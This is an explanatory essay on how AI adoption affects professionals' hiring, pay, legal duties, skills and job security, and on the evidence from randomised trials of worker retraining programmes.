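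The penalty experiments also leave out the main reason to hire an AI user, which is that the employer hopes to get more or better work. Acar and colleagues held the code constant. In the BCG trial, GPT-4 raised the marks for consultants' work on the shoe tasks by far more than 9%, so the AI users would still have scored higher if graders had known who they were and marked them down by 9%. This comparison is rough, because rating a person's competence differs from rating her work, but it suggests that a large gain in quality could outweigh the penalty, though a small gain might not.

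How evaluators judge applicants who use AI also depends on whether they use it themselves. The people who hired fewer AI users in the experiments by Reif and colleagues did not use AI, and recruiters who seldom used it gave AI skills little or no credit. Mentioning AI may therefore help an applicant with one employer and hurt with another.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people objected most to using AI for social tasks, where it can suggest that someone does not care, and much less to using it for writing code or organising schedules. This fits the finding that the recruiters were willing to reward AI skills in office assistants and engineers. It fits less well with the 9% penalty for code, though people can object to AI less in programming than in social tasks and still object to it.

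The penalty also gives workers a reason to hide their use of AI. This may be part of why users' pay has not risen, at least where employers let staff choose whether to use it.

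## Whether a professional can still work without AI

An accountant who avoids AI may have to apply for more jobs before she gets one, but she can keep working without it if her employer and her profession's rules allow this, clients pay enough to cover the extra hours, and she stays good at the work.

### Employers that require AI

The clearest case of a company firing people for not using AI is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had bought every engineer licences for two coding assistants. Some colleagues thought it would take several quarters to get everyone started, but he gave the engineers until the end of the week. According to Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools*, those who had not started had to explain why to him on a Saturday. Some had just returned from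 a trip, but he fired those who, in his view, had no good reason.

These engineers lost their jobs for ignoring an order to start using a tool. Nobody had shown that colleagues who used it did better work, and a week would have been too short to find out. Adopting the tool did not make the others safe either. When Coinbase laid off 14% of its staff in May 2026, Armstrong said that AI now let engineers deliver work far faster (Fortune, 2026). Any engineers laid off then had probably been using AI for months.

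Other companies have tied AI to appraisals and promotion. In a memo of 20 March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, called effective use of AI a "fundamental expectation" of all employees. BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job* reports that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Fortune (2025) reported that teams had to show why AI could not do the work before they could ask for more staff. That rule hurts applicants whether or not they use AI, because the job they would have applied for may never be created.

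The consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers in February 2026 that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) reports that the firm also began recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions* reports that the policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and Americans who work on government contracts. A manager who is not exempt could avoid AI and keep her job under this policy, but she could not expect to be promoted to leadership.

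### Dropping the usage targets

Meta, the owner of Facebook, went further and then reversed course. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) describes a memo telling staff that reviews would reward their "AI-driven impact". One employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill use. Their combined use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026), or about 700 million per person. Some employees told WIRED that colleagues had prompted AI repeatedly just to raise their numbers.

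Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, and about two dozen of those workers sued in July. They argued that Meta had sorted staff under labels such as "AI Native", which penalised people who could not build up AI usage while on health or family leave. Meta denies the allegations and says it never used the labels to evaluate performance. *Can you prove AI fired you?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge declined to block 26 of the dismissals because the employees had trouble proving how Meta had chosen whom to dismiss. The claim that Meta dismissed people for using too little AI therefore remains unproven.

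In September, Meta removed "usage of AI" from its review criteria and told engineers it would not judge them by token counts. Under the new guidance, results "can be supported by AI or other means." WIRED also reports that Meta had called off plans for another large round of layoffs, partly because reliance on AI had led to more software bugs.

Amazon closed a similar leaderboard, Kirorank, in May 2026, after employees ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb it. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, Amazon says that employees built the leaderboard without formal approval, and that the company neither requires teams to use AI nor measures performance by usage. But it had set a target of more than 80% for AI use, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI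 leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

Cost was one reason to stop rewarding AI use for its own sake. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, and that its chief operating officer saw no measurable increase in projects or productivity. Other employers have kept their targets. A *Washington Post* report from November 2026, summarised in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), describes workplaces that require workers to use a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms.

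Even without a target for AI use, a manager can expect employees to work as fast as they would with AI. An engineer at Meta may now be free to write code by hand, but her reviewers will compare her results with those of colleagues who use AI.

### Layoffs among users and non-users

The best evidence that non-users lose their jobs more often comes from Gallup's February 2026 survey, which included 660 people who were unemployed because of a layoff. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports that 62% of them used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people with jobs. The difference remained after controlling for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. It was largest in technology, where people who used AI less than monthly had an estimated layoff probability of about 18%, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly, according to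 Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026).

This fits the saying, and the data are more than a year newer than the Danish pay records, which showed no such gap. But the threefold difference rests on few laid-off workers, since only about 86 of the 660 (13%) had worked in technology. James and Pendell also accept that differences in skills or type of role could explain the pattern. For example, a company that closes its hardware support desk and keeps its programmers will mostly lay off people who had less use for AI.

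The survey also counted only people who were still out of work. Someone who lost a job in October and found another in December would count as employed. If AI users have an advantage in hiring and find new jobs faster, they will be rarer among the unemployed even if employers lay them off just as often.

Only 1% of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs. Their employers may not have told them the real reason, so the figure is weak evidence about AI's indirect effects. Half of the people with jobs hardly used AI, so working without it is still common, though much less so in programming.

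### A right to refuse

American employees have a limited legal right to refuse to use AI because of their beliefs. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, asked for an exemption in August 2026. As a Humanist, he believes that people must take moral responsibility for their own judgements and should not hand them to a machine. The university granted his request in September, according to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A technology company had granted a similar exemption in May to Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist.

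Both relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects sincere religious beliefs and comparable non-religious ones. An employer can refuse only if an exemption would impose a substantial cost on the business. The university could easily exempt Durman because it did not require anyone to use AI. A software company could argue that an engineer who takes twice as long without AI imposes a substantial cost. Both employers agreed to the exemptions, so no court has ruled on either case. Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work* that the exemptions therefore set no precedent. The law does not cover people who simply dislike AI or think it makes their work worse.

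Hollywood's screenwriters gained a broader right by bargaining. The agreement that ended their 2023 strike barred studios from requiring a writer to use AI software, whatever the writer's reason for refusing. Few other professionals have a union strong enough to win such a clause.

### What the law expects of lawyers

Lawyers in the United States have a duty of competence, and bar associations have issued guidance on how it applies to AI. Conley (2025), in *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI*, concludes from this guidance that a lawyer must know enough about a tool's risks and benefits to judge whether using it for a particular task is in the client's interest. A lawyer can therefore decide against using AI, but may need to learn something about it to decide properly.

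In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 called it "conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use" AI for certain tasks, if the tools become much better or faster and everyone comes to expect them. Ratnaswamy, in *When Might a Lawyer—or Client—Be Ethically Required to Use AI?*, weighs the duties of competence and reasonable fees, which could lead to such a requirement, against lawyers' wide discretion over how they work. Barone, in *Is saying no to AI saying yes to legal malpractice?*, asks whether refusing AI could already be a breach of duty. By contrast, Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) argues that lawyers' use of AI is still hard to reconcile with the ethics rules.

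For a professional who works without AI, fees are likely to become a problem before competence does. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends five hours on research that her competitors finish in two with AI. She would bill $1,500, while they would bill $600. Once $600 is the normal price, a client could call the extra $900 unreasonable. She could still do the research unaided, but she might be able to charge for only two of her five hours.

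Khoury's *Is AI Required in the Courtroom?* describes a 2018 Ontario ruling, made before ChatGPT existed, in which a judge struck out a $900 charge for legal research and suggested that AI could have done the work. The ruling reduced what the losing side had to pay towards the winner's legal costs, but it did not discipline the lawyer. No regulator appears to have punished a lawyer for working without AI.

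Courts have punished many lawyers for using AI carelessly. In New York's first appellate decision on the subject, the court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over invented citations but stressed that AI is not forbidden, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. A Chicago law firm and one of its lawyers had to pay about $60,000 for a brief that cited cases AI had made up, according to Segal McCambridge's *The Perils of Blind Faith in Artificial Intelligence*.

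New York's current rules take the same approach. Since June 2026, lawyers there have been allowed to prepare court filings with AI without disclosing it, but they must check for themselves that nothing is fabricated (McKinstry, Howington and Strickland, 2026, *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards*). In October, the state's bar association approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cover checking AI-assisted work, telling clients about it and charging for it. For now, the risk of discipline gives lawyers a reason to use AI carefully but little reason to adopt it.

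### What the law expects of doctors

When a patient sues for malpractice, an American court mostly asks whether the doctor did what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. This standard of care changes as doctors' usual practice changes. While few colleagues use an AI tool, working without it is normal, and using it without checking the results may be negligent. Once nearly all of them use it because it catches cancers they would otherwise miss, a doctor who refuses will find it harder to defend a missed cancer.

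Courts can also decide that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt a technology. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, the court did not accept custom as a defence. Judges usually defer more to custom in medicine, but the case shows how a duty to use a cheap and reliable technology could arise before most people have adopted it.

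### What clients would have to pay

A professional who works without AI must either find clients who will pay more or accept a lower income. How much more they must pay depends on how much faster AI makes her competitors and how much of the job it speeds up. In the trial of newer legal tools, productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks, but a lawyer also spends time in court, on the phone and with clients. The table shows how far above the going price she would have to charge to earn as much per hour as an AI user, assuming that competition passes the whole gain on to clients through lower prices.

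| Share of working time on tasks that AI speeds up | Premium needed if AI raises output on them by 50% | Premium needed if AI raises output on them by 130% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 25% | 9% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 39% |
| 100% | 50% | 130% |

A lawyer who works without AI can make up the difference with slightly longer hours or a good reputation if AI would speed up only a tenth of her work. A translator or copywriter whose whole job is drafting text would have to find clients willing to pay far above the going rate.

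Some customers do value human work more. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,965 people, who valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they could not tell it from human art. But people rating a picture in an experiment don't have to buy it. On the stock image marketplace, where buyers could see which pictures were AI-made and paid the same for either kind, sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. If many of those buyers had been willing to pay extra for human work, they would surely have chosen it at the same price.

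Customers also need to know what they are buying. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, began certifying books as "Human Authored" in 2025. The certificate relies largely on the author's word, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished text whether AI helped. As AI gets better at imitating human writing, buyers have to trust the seller more. This may help writers with a loyal readership, but probably not those who sell product descriptions to strangers.

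Outright bans on AI help professionals who work without it, since they remove competition from AI users wherever the ban applies. Getty Images has refused AI-generated pictures since 2022. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would not consider grant applications that AI had substantially written. But a ban protects unaided work only as long as customers stay, and photographers on a site that bans AI still compete with sites that allow it. There is no good evidence yet that clients in law, accounting or programming pay a premium for work done without AI.

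### Losing the skill

Workers who use AI for years may not be able to work without it. Some experienced programmers in METR's second trial turned down paid work without AI, though they may have been unwilling rather than unable. But doctors in Poland seem to have become worse, after using AI, at an examination they had done thousands of times.

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who were very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4%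 of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth.

The researchers did not assign the doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. One sign of this is that even in examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the rate before AI arrived. Either the doctors' skills had faded so much that AI only partly made up for the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the second explanation is even partly right, the doctors lost less skill than the headline figure suggests.

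Randomised trials avoid that problem, though they cover much shorter periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those who had used the assistant had learned less, and they had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

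How programmers used AI seemed to matter. Those who let it write the code did worst in the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things did about as well as people without AI. The programmers chose how to use AI, so the better learners may have been more curious. Still, the result fits the trial in which law students who had used AI to work through their sources later did better without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a set of trials with about 1,200 people. After about ten minutes of solving problems with AI's help, participants who lost that help did worse and gave up more often than those who had worked alone throughout. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to do arithmetic, so they had probably got used to quick answers and found it frustrating to go back. That might wear off after a day. If it does not, someone who uses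 AI every day would get much less practice at the difficult parts of the job, where persistence matters most.

### Whether supervising AI takes the old skills

The main argument for keeping up unaided practice is that people who check AI's work need the knowledge that comes from doing such work themselves. Suppose AI gives the right answer in 90% of cases, and a tax adviser wrongly overrules 2% of those right answers. If she also corrects half of its mistakes, the final answer is right in 93.2% of cases. If years of relying on AI have weakened her judgement and she corrects only one mistake in ten, the figure falls to 89.2%, and her employer would get more right answers by using AI alone.

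Beginners have a harder problem, since they have no old skills to preserve. A junior lawyer used to learn what a sound contract looks like by drafting contracts and having a senior colleague correct them. If AI writes the drafts, she may become responsible for checking contracts without ever having written one. The firm saves money now but runs short of competent supervisors in ten years. No single firm has much reason to prevent this shortage, because the juniors it trains can leave for a competitor.

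A common response to the loss of unaided skill is that the skills people need will change, as they have before. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but this rarely matters because they don't need one to catch a calculator's errors. On this view, a doctor who becomes worse at finding adenomas without AI has lost nothing important, as long as the AI is always available and finds more than she ever did. She could put the effort of maintaining that skill into learning where the AI makes mistakes, or into talking to patients.

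The value of practising without AI may depend on the work. GPT-6 Astra made one real mistake in 50 physics calculations, so practising such calculations by hand may soon be of little use. On paid freelance projects, the best agent tested fell short of the professional about five times out of six, and clients need someone who can see why. Practice remains useful wherever AI makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice. Since nobody knows how long AI will keep making a given kind of mistake, it seems sensible for a professional to do some of her work unaided, even if AI would do it faster.

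### Radiologists since 2017

The claim that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't is now nine years old, so it has had longer to be tested in radiology than in any other profession. About two-thirds of American radiology departments use AI in some way, roughly twice the share in 2019, according to a survey cited in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. More than three-quarters of the AI software that US regulators have cleared for medical use is for radiology.

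Hospitals, meanwhile, have wanted more radiologists than they could find. In *Works in Progress* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after adjusting for inflation of about 36%.

There is no sign that many radiologists who work without AI have lost their jobs, and it would be surprising in such a market if they had. A third of departments were still working without AI. But nobody seems to have tracked individual radiologists by their use of AI, so non-users could have fallen slightly behind in pay or promotion without anyone noticing.

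Individual radiologists also have little opportunity to compete with one another by using AI. The hospital usually buys the software and connects it to the system on which everyone reads scans, so the whole department starts using it at once. Most of the tools look for one kind of abnormality and don't change the rest of the job. Some add work, because a radiologist has to follow up every false alarm. Curtis Langlotz, who made the original prediction, told the *Washington Post* that he thought this had slowed adoption.

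The law protects radiologists too. In the United States, a licensed physician has to approve whatever the AI finds and is liable for mistakes. That requirement keeps a person in the job even where software could read the scans, and it applies whether or not the radiologist likes AI.

A large Swedish trial shows how jobs could still disappear. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which AI took over much of the second reading, and both found cancer at similar rates. AI reduced the reading work by 44%, according to the trial's report in *The Lancet Oncology* (2023). A clinic that adopted this system would need fewer hours from its radiologists, even though all of them would be using AI. The European Union has also cleared a tool from the company Oxipit that reads some chest X-rays without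 a radiologist.

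## Randomised trials of retraining programmes

If a clinic needs fewer radiologists because of AI, more training in AI will not restore the lost jobs. The usual policy response is to retrain workers for a different occupation. Researchers have run randomised trials of such retraining since the 1970s, so the evidence on it goes back much further than the evidence on AI.

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 56 randomised American studies in a paper Anthropic published in August 2026. On average, offering someone a place on a programme raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The cost was about $13,000.

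*No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026), an article for the education news site Work Shift, gives slightly lower figures from the review, about two points and $800 a year. The courses took six months on average and mostly prepared young and low-income jobseekers for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. The review left out apprenticeships and community colleges, so its averages do not cover longer routes into a new occupation.

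Anthropic would benefit if the public believed that retraining can repair the damage AI does to jobs. But the review concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, so this interest does not seem to have shaped the main result. Anthropic's own model, Claude, extracted results from the studies, which is a good reason for other researchers to check those results.

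### Being offered a place and taking it

The $1,000 is an average over everyone offered a place, including people who never attended, so the effect on those who did attend is larger.

Suppose a programme offers places to 100 people, and 70 attend. Of another 100 people who get no offer, 20 find a similar course elsewhere, so the offers put 50 more people through training. If the first group earns an average of $1,000 a year more per person than the second, the total gain is $100,000 a year, or $2,000 for each of those 50. This assumes that an offer does not affect the earnings of people who would have made the same choice about training without it.

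A government deciding whether to fund the programme needs the $1,000 figure, because it cannot make everyone attend. A laid-off worker deciding whether to enrol will be more interested in the $2,000 figure. Costs and gains must be measured on the same basis. If the course costs $13,000 for each person who attends, and 70 out of 100 do, the cost per offer is $9,100. Comparing the gain per offer with the $13,000 cost per trainee would make the programme look worse than it is.

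Comparing people who finished the course with people who dropped out would reintroduce selection bias, since those who finish are likely to be healthier, more motivated or better supported at home.

### How long the gains have to last

According to Anthropic, the government recovers more than half of what it spends, and programmes roughly break even overall. The first result counts only the government's money, while the second also counts what trainees gain. Suppose the government spends $13,000 on a trainee who then earns an extra $14,000 over her working life, in today's money. The government recovers $7,000 of that through higher taxes and lower benefits, and she keeps the other $7,000. The government has lost $6,000, but her gain is larger, so together they are $1,000 better off.

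The result depends heavily on how long the higher earnings last. The table values a gain of $1,000 a year at a discount rate of 3%, so $1,030 next year counts the same as $1,000 now.

| Years the gain lasts | Value of the gain today | Value minus a cost of $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,580 | −$8,420 |
| 10 | $8,530 | −$4,470 |
| 15 | $11,940 | −$1,060 |
| 20 | $14,880 | +$1,880 |
| 30 | $19,600 | +$6,600 |

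At this rate, the programme breaks even after about 17 years. With a gain of $800 a year, it would take about 23. A 55-year-old trainee is unlikely to work that long, so the average programme would probably not pay for itself at that age.

Few trials follow people for 17 years, so researchers have to make assumptions about the later years. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an AI-written summary of the review, reports that the employment gain fell from 2.8 percentage points in the second year to 1.7 in years three to five. It estimates the lifetime earnings gain at $14,146, which fits Anthropic's statement that programmes roughly break even. But an annual gain of $1,000 that shrank by a tenth every year would be worth only about $7,700 today, however long the trainee kept working.

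The national trial of Job Corps, a federal programme that houses and trains disadvantaged young people, shows that early results can mislead. Participants reported higher earnings than the control group in the third and fourth years after enrolment, but tax records later showed that most of the gain had faded. Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff now put the programme's effect at close to zero.

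### Paying for training through American job centres

The US Workforce Investment Act governed federal job centres from 1998 until Congress replaced it in 2014. The national evaluation of its programmes for adults and laid-off workers began enrolling people in November 2011. Researchers randomly assigned about 35,000 jobseekers in 28 areas to three levels of help. One group could use only basic services such as job listings. Another also got help from staff, such as career counselling, and a third could get money for training as well.

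After 30 months, people who could get help from staff had earned more than those who could get only basic services. Offering training money as well had no clear further effect on earnings.

The courses may still have been useful. Many people in the other groups enrolled in training with their own money or other grants, so the trial measured the effect of extra funding rather than of training itself. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a course that may have kept someone out of work for the first year. Still, the result weakens the case for helping displaced workers by giving them more money for courses.

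In *Providing Disadvantaged Workers with Skills to Succeed in the Labor Market*, McConnell, Perez-Johnson and Berk write that training often disappoints because too many people drop out and too many do not find a job in the occupation they trained for. Someone who trains as a medical coder but ends up working in a shop, for example, gets little benefit from the training.

An earlier estimate, made without random assignment, was much more favourable. It put the gain from Workforce Investment Act programmes at about $2,400 a year for women and $1,700 for men, according to The Nation's *When Workplace Training Programs Actually Hinder Workers*. Selection may explain some of the difference, but the earlier estimate also covered different years and compared different services.

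Only about 5% of people who use the present system get any retraining, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026).

### Programmes built around one industry

Sector programmes, which train people for jobs in one growing industry with the help of its employers, do much better than the average programme. J-PAL (2022), a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reviewed four evaluations covering nine such programmes and found large gains in employment and earnings. The best have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Work Shift.

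Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished secondary school but have few prospects of a well-paid job. They spend six months training for work in fields such as IT or finance, then six months as interns at a company. In a trial with 2,544 young adults, those offered a place earned less than the control group during the programme year. Afterwards, the group offered a place earned roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than the control group, and the gain was still there in the seventh year.

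Abt Global's *Building back better opportunities for young adults and businesses* (2021) puts the cost of Year Up at $28,290 per participant, more than twice the average in Anthropic's review. Employers pay three-fifths of this, about $17,000, in fees for their interns. Year Up is still a much better investment, because participants' extra earnings of $7,000 a year would cover the full cost in a little over four years, compared with about 17 for the average programme.

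Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, supports adults through community college courses that lead to jobs in industries such as health care. Its trial followed 410 people, most of them women, who wanted to train for health care jobs. Those offered support earned no more than the control group at first, because many were still studying, but by the ninth year they earned about $5,000 a year more. A follow-up of one or two years would have missed this gain.

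### Why these programmes do better

The main difference seems to be the jobs people get afterwards. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* summarises research by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, who attribute the gains to training people for well-paid sectors, giving them certificates that many employers recognise, and removing barriers to those sectors. A worker who moves from retail to IT support gets a rise even if she is no better than the average technician.

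*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, by Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, supports this explanation.

Chetty and his colleagues used American tax records to estimate what trainees would have earned without training, and checked the method against 37 randomised trials. The programmes that placed the most people in jobs in their target sector raised earnings the most, and the gains lasted even after people left those first jobs. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in showing that they work.

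Close ties with employers make such placements easier. Programme staff who talk to local companies every month can also update a course that might otherwise teach software those companies stopped using years ago. Companies that pay for Year Up's interns have a reason to help them succeed, and can try them out before deciding whether to hire them.

Sector programmes also screen their applicants. The Stochastic Parrot reports that Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs, and three other programmes accept only about one applicant in five. This does not bias their trials, because researchers randomise only people who have passed the screening, but it means the trials measure the effect only on people the programme would accept. If 500 people apply and the 100 accepted each gain $7,000 a year, the average gain is $1,400 per applicant. That is not far above the $1,000 per offer from an average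 programme, although the two groups of applicants may be very different.

### Why copies often fail

In two trials that began in the 1980s, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, raised its trainees' earnings considerably. The federal government then paid for copies in other cities, but a trial of the copies found no lasting gains overall. Many of them lacked the original's close links with employers.

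Even organisations that follow the same plan get different results. In the WorkAdvance trial, four organisations used one model, which combined screening, training, job placement and support after hiring. At Per Scholas, people offered a place earned about a quarter more than the control group in the second year. The gains at the other three were smaller or less certain.

Roodman and Massenkoff point out that programmes can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills a region needs. A new programme can copy a timetable and a textbook in a few weeks, but local companies have no reason yet to trust its graduates. AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence-based sector training* therefore advises funders to stay close to the original model and allow enough time for results. Even following this advice may not be enough, since Chetty and colleagues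 found that the same programme's effects varied substantially between places and over time.

Even an exact copy of a successful programme is likely to raise earnings by less than the original trial suggested, because people choose to copy the programmes with the best results, which are often partly due to luck. Suppose 50 programmes all raise earnings by $1,000, and chance typically moves each trial's estimate up or down by $1,500. The programme with the best result would appear to raise earnings by about $4,400, but an exact copy would raise them by only $1,000. Luck is unlikely to explain the results of Year Up and Per Scholas, however, because each has done well in two separate trials.

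Trials rarely show which part of a programme matters most, since people usually get all of it or none. Roosevelt Institute (2020) argues that experiments alone cannot show which programmes will work elsewhere or at a larger scale. *What Works at Scale?* adds that most programmes in recent trials were small and concentrated in the largest cities.

Large government programmes have usually had smaller effects. VoxDev, a site about development economics, describes trials of five that each trained at least 5,000 people in a year. None raised employment by more than two percentage points, compared with an average of 4.0 across all the programmes it considers. A programme that grows quickly may have to hire less experienced teachers and must find many more employers willing to take its graduates.

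### Larger gains in Europe

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) reviewed 207 studies from around the world, with 857 estimates of the effects of programmes for jobseekers. About half the estimates concern training, and the rest cover help with job search, subsidised jobs and mixtures of these. The programmes typically raised employment by 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after they ended, 3 to 5 points in the second year and 5 to 12 points after that. For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to have a job than those who only finished high school.

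Training contributed much of that growth, whereas help with job search had similar effects early and late. One reason is that trainees are not looking for work while they are in class, so they start behind and need time to catch up.

The gains of 5 to 12 points are much larger than those in Anthropic's review, but the two are hard to compare. Only 57 of the 857 estimates come from the United States, compared with 253 from Germany, and many measure the effect of taking part in a programme rather than of being offered a place. Only 16% of the estimates cover effects more than two years after the programme ended, and those estimates may come from better programmes. The lack of random assignment in many of the studies is less likely to explain the larger gains, because Card and colleagues found similar average effects in studies with and without it.

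Other reviews report smaller gains. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 40 programmes for unemployed workers. The programmes raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points on average and wages by 0.08 standard deviations. If wages followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a worker from the middle to about the 53rd percentile. Programmes seemed to work better if they taught technical skills, combined classroom teaching with practice on the job or involved private companies, much like the American sector programmes. Britain's What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth (2016) found 71 evaluations that met its standards, about half of which reported positive effects.

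### Jobs that trainees take from other people

A trial can show that a training programme helped its trainees even if the programme created no jobs. Suppose a hospital has ten vacancies for technicians, and ten trainees fill them. Without the programme, the hospital would have hired ten other applicants. The trainees do better than the control group, so the trial shows a gain, but the number of people in work has not changed. The trainees have displaced other applicants, much as AI users are said to displace non-users.

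Card and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the studies they reviewed ignore the effects on jobseekers who do not get help. They point to an exception from 2013 by Crépon and colleagues, who assigned intensive help to a larger share of young jobseekers in some areas of France than in others. The jobseekers who got help found work sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not.

Sector programmes should displace fewer other workers when they train people for jobs that employers cannot fill. If ten trainees fill vacancies that would have stayed empty, ten more people are in work, and the jobs the trainees left or would have taken are open to others. This benefit depends on the shortage lasting. A programme that places 100 IT technicians a year may do very well in a city that needs 500, but much worse if ten other programmes copy it or AI takes over the technicians' work.

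### People who had more to lose

Most people in these trials were unemployed or badly paid, so almost any steady job was an improvement. A professional who loses her job to AI has a much higher salary to replace. Suppose an analyst used to earn $90,000, and the best job she can find without retraining pays $55,000. A sector programme that raised her pay by $7,000 would be as successful as Year Up, but she would still earn $28,000 a year less than before.

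Lower pay in the next job is the main loss for most displaced workers, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. After a six-month course, an analyst may find work quickly but still earn less than before. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sector programmes are not meant for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their former earnings.

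Mass displacement would also create conditions in which few of these trials have tested retraining. The Workforce Investment Act trial came fairly close, since it included laid-off workers and began when American unemployment was above 8%. Card and colleagues found larger effects in recessions, perhaps because people give up fewer chances of a job while they train. But this was mainly true of short recessions, after which employers started hiring again. If AI permanently reduced the demand for office workers, trainees might finish their courses and find that the jobs had not come back.

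The average effect is also small compared with the problem retraining would have to solve. Suppose unemployment rose to 10% and the government offered every unemployed person a place on a retraining programme. If the offers raised employment among them by 2.5 percentage points, and nobody else lost a job as a result, unemployment would fall to 9.75%.

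## Retraining for professionals and other AI-exposed workers

Hardly anyone has tested retraining on well-paid professionals who lost their jobs to AI. The closest evidence comes from American job centres, which now operate under the 2014 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the successor to the Workforce Investment Act. Two recent studies of their records reach quite different conclusions.

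### Higher pay after training

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, starts with more than 1.6 million periods of government-funded training between 2012 and 2023. It uses only about 108,000 of them, because many local offices do not report people's occupations before and after the course. The researchers matched each trainee with a jobseeker who had received help with job search but no training, had left the programme in the same year, and came from the same broad group of occupations and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. The two were also as similar as possible in age, sex, education and location.

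In the three quarters after the programme, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with, a gain of roughly 14%. Trainees from the less exposed half gained about a third more. These figures are in 2010 prices, and prices have since risen by about half.

People who trained for an occupation highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all trainees from exposed occupations. This group includes anyone who trained for an ordinary office job, even if the course did not cover AI, so the lower gain does not mean that AI skills are worth less than other skills.

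In a later version of the study, which adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because more of the gain came from moves into less exposed work. Employers were short of staff in those years and may have hired trainees they would otherwise have turned down. If so, the gains could shrink when many people lose their jobs at once.

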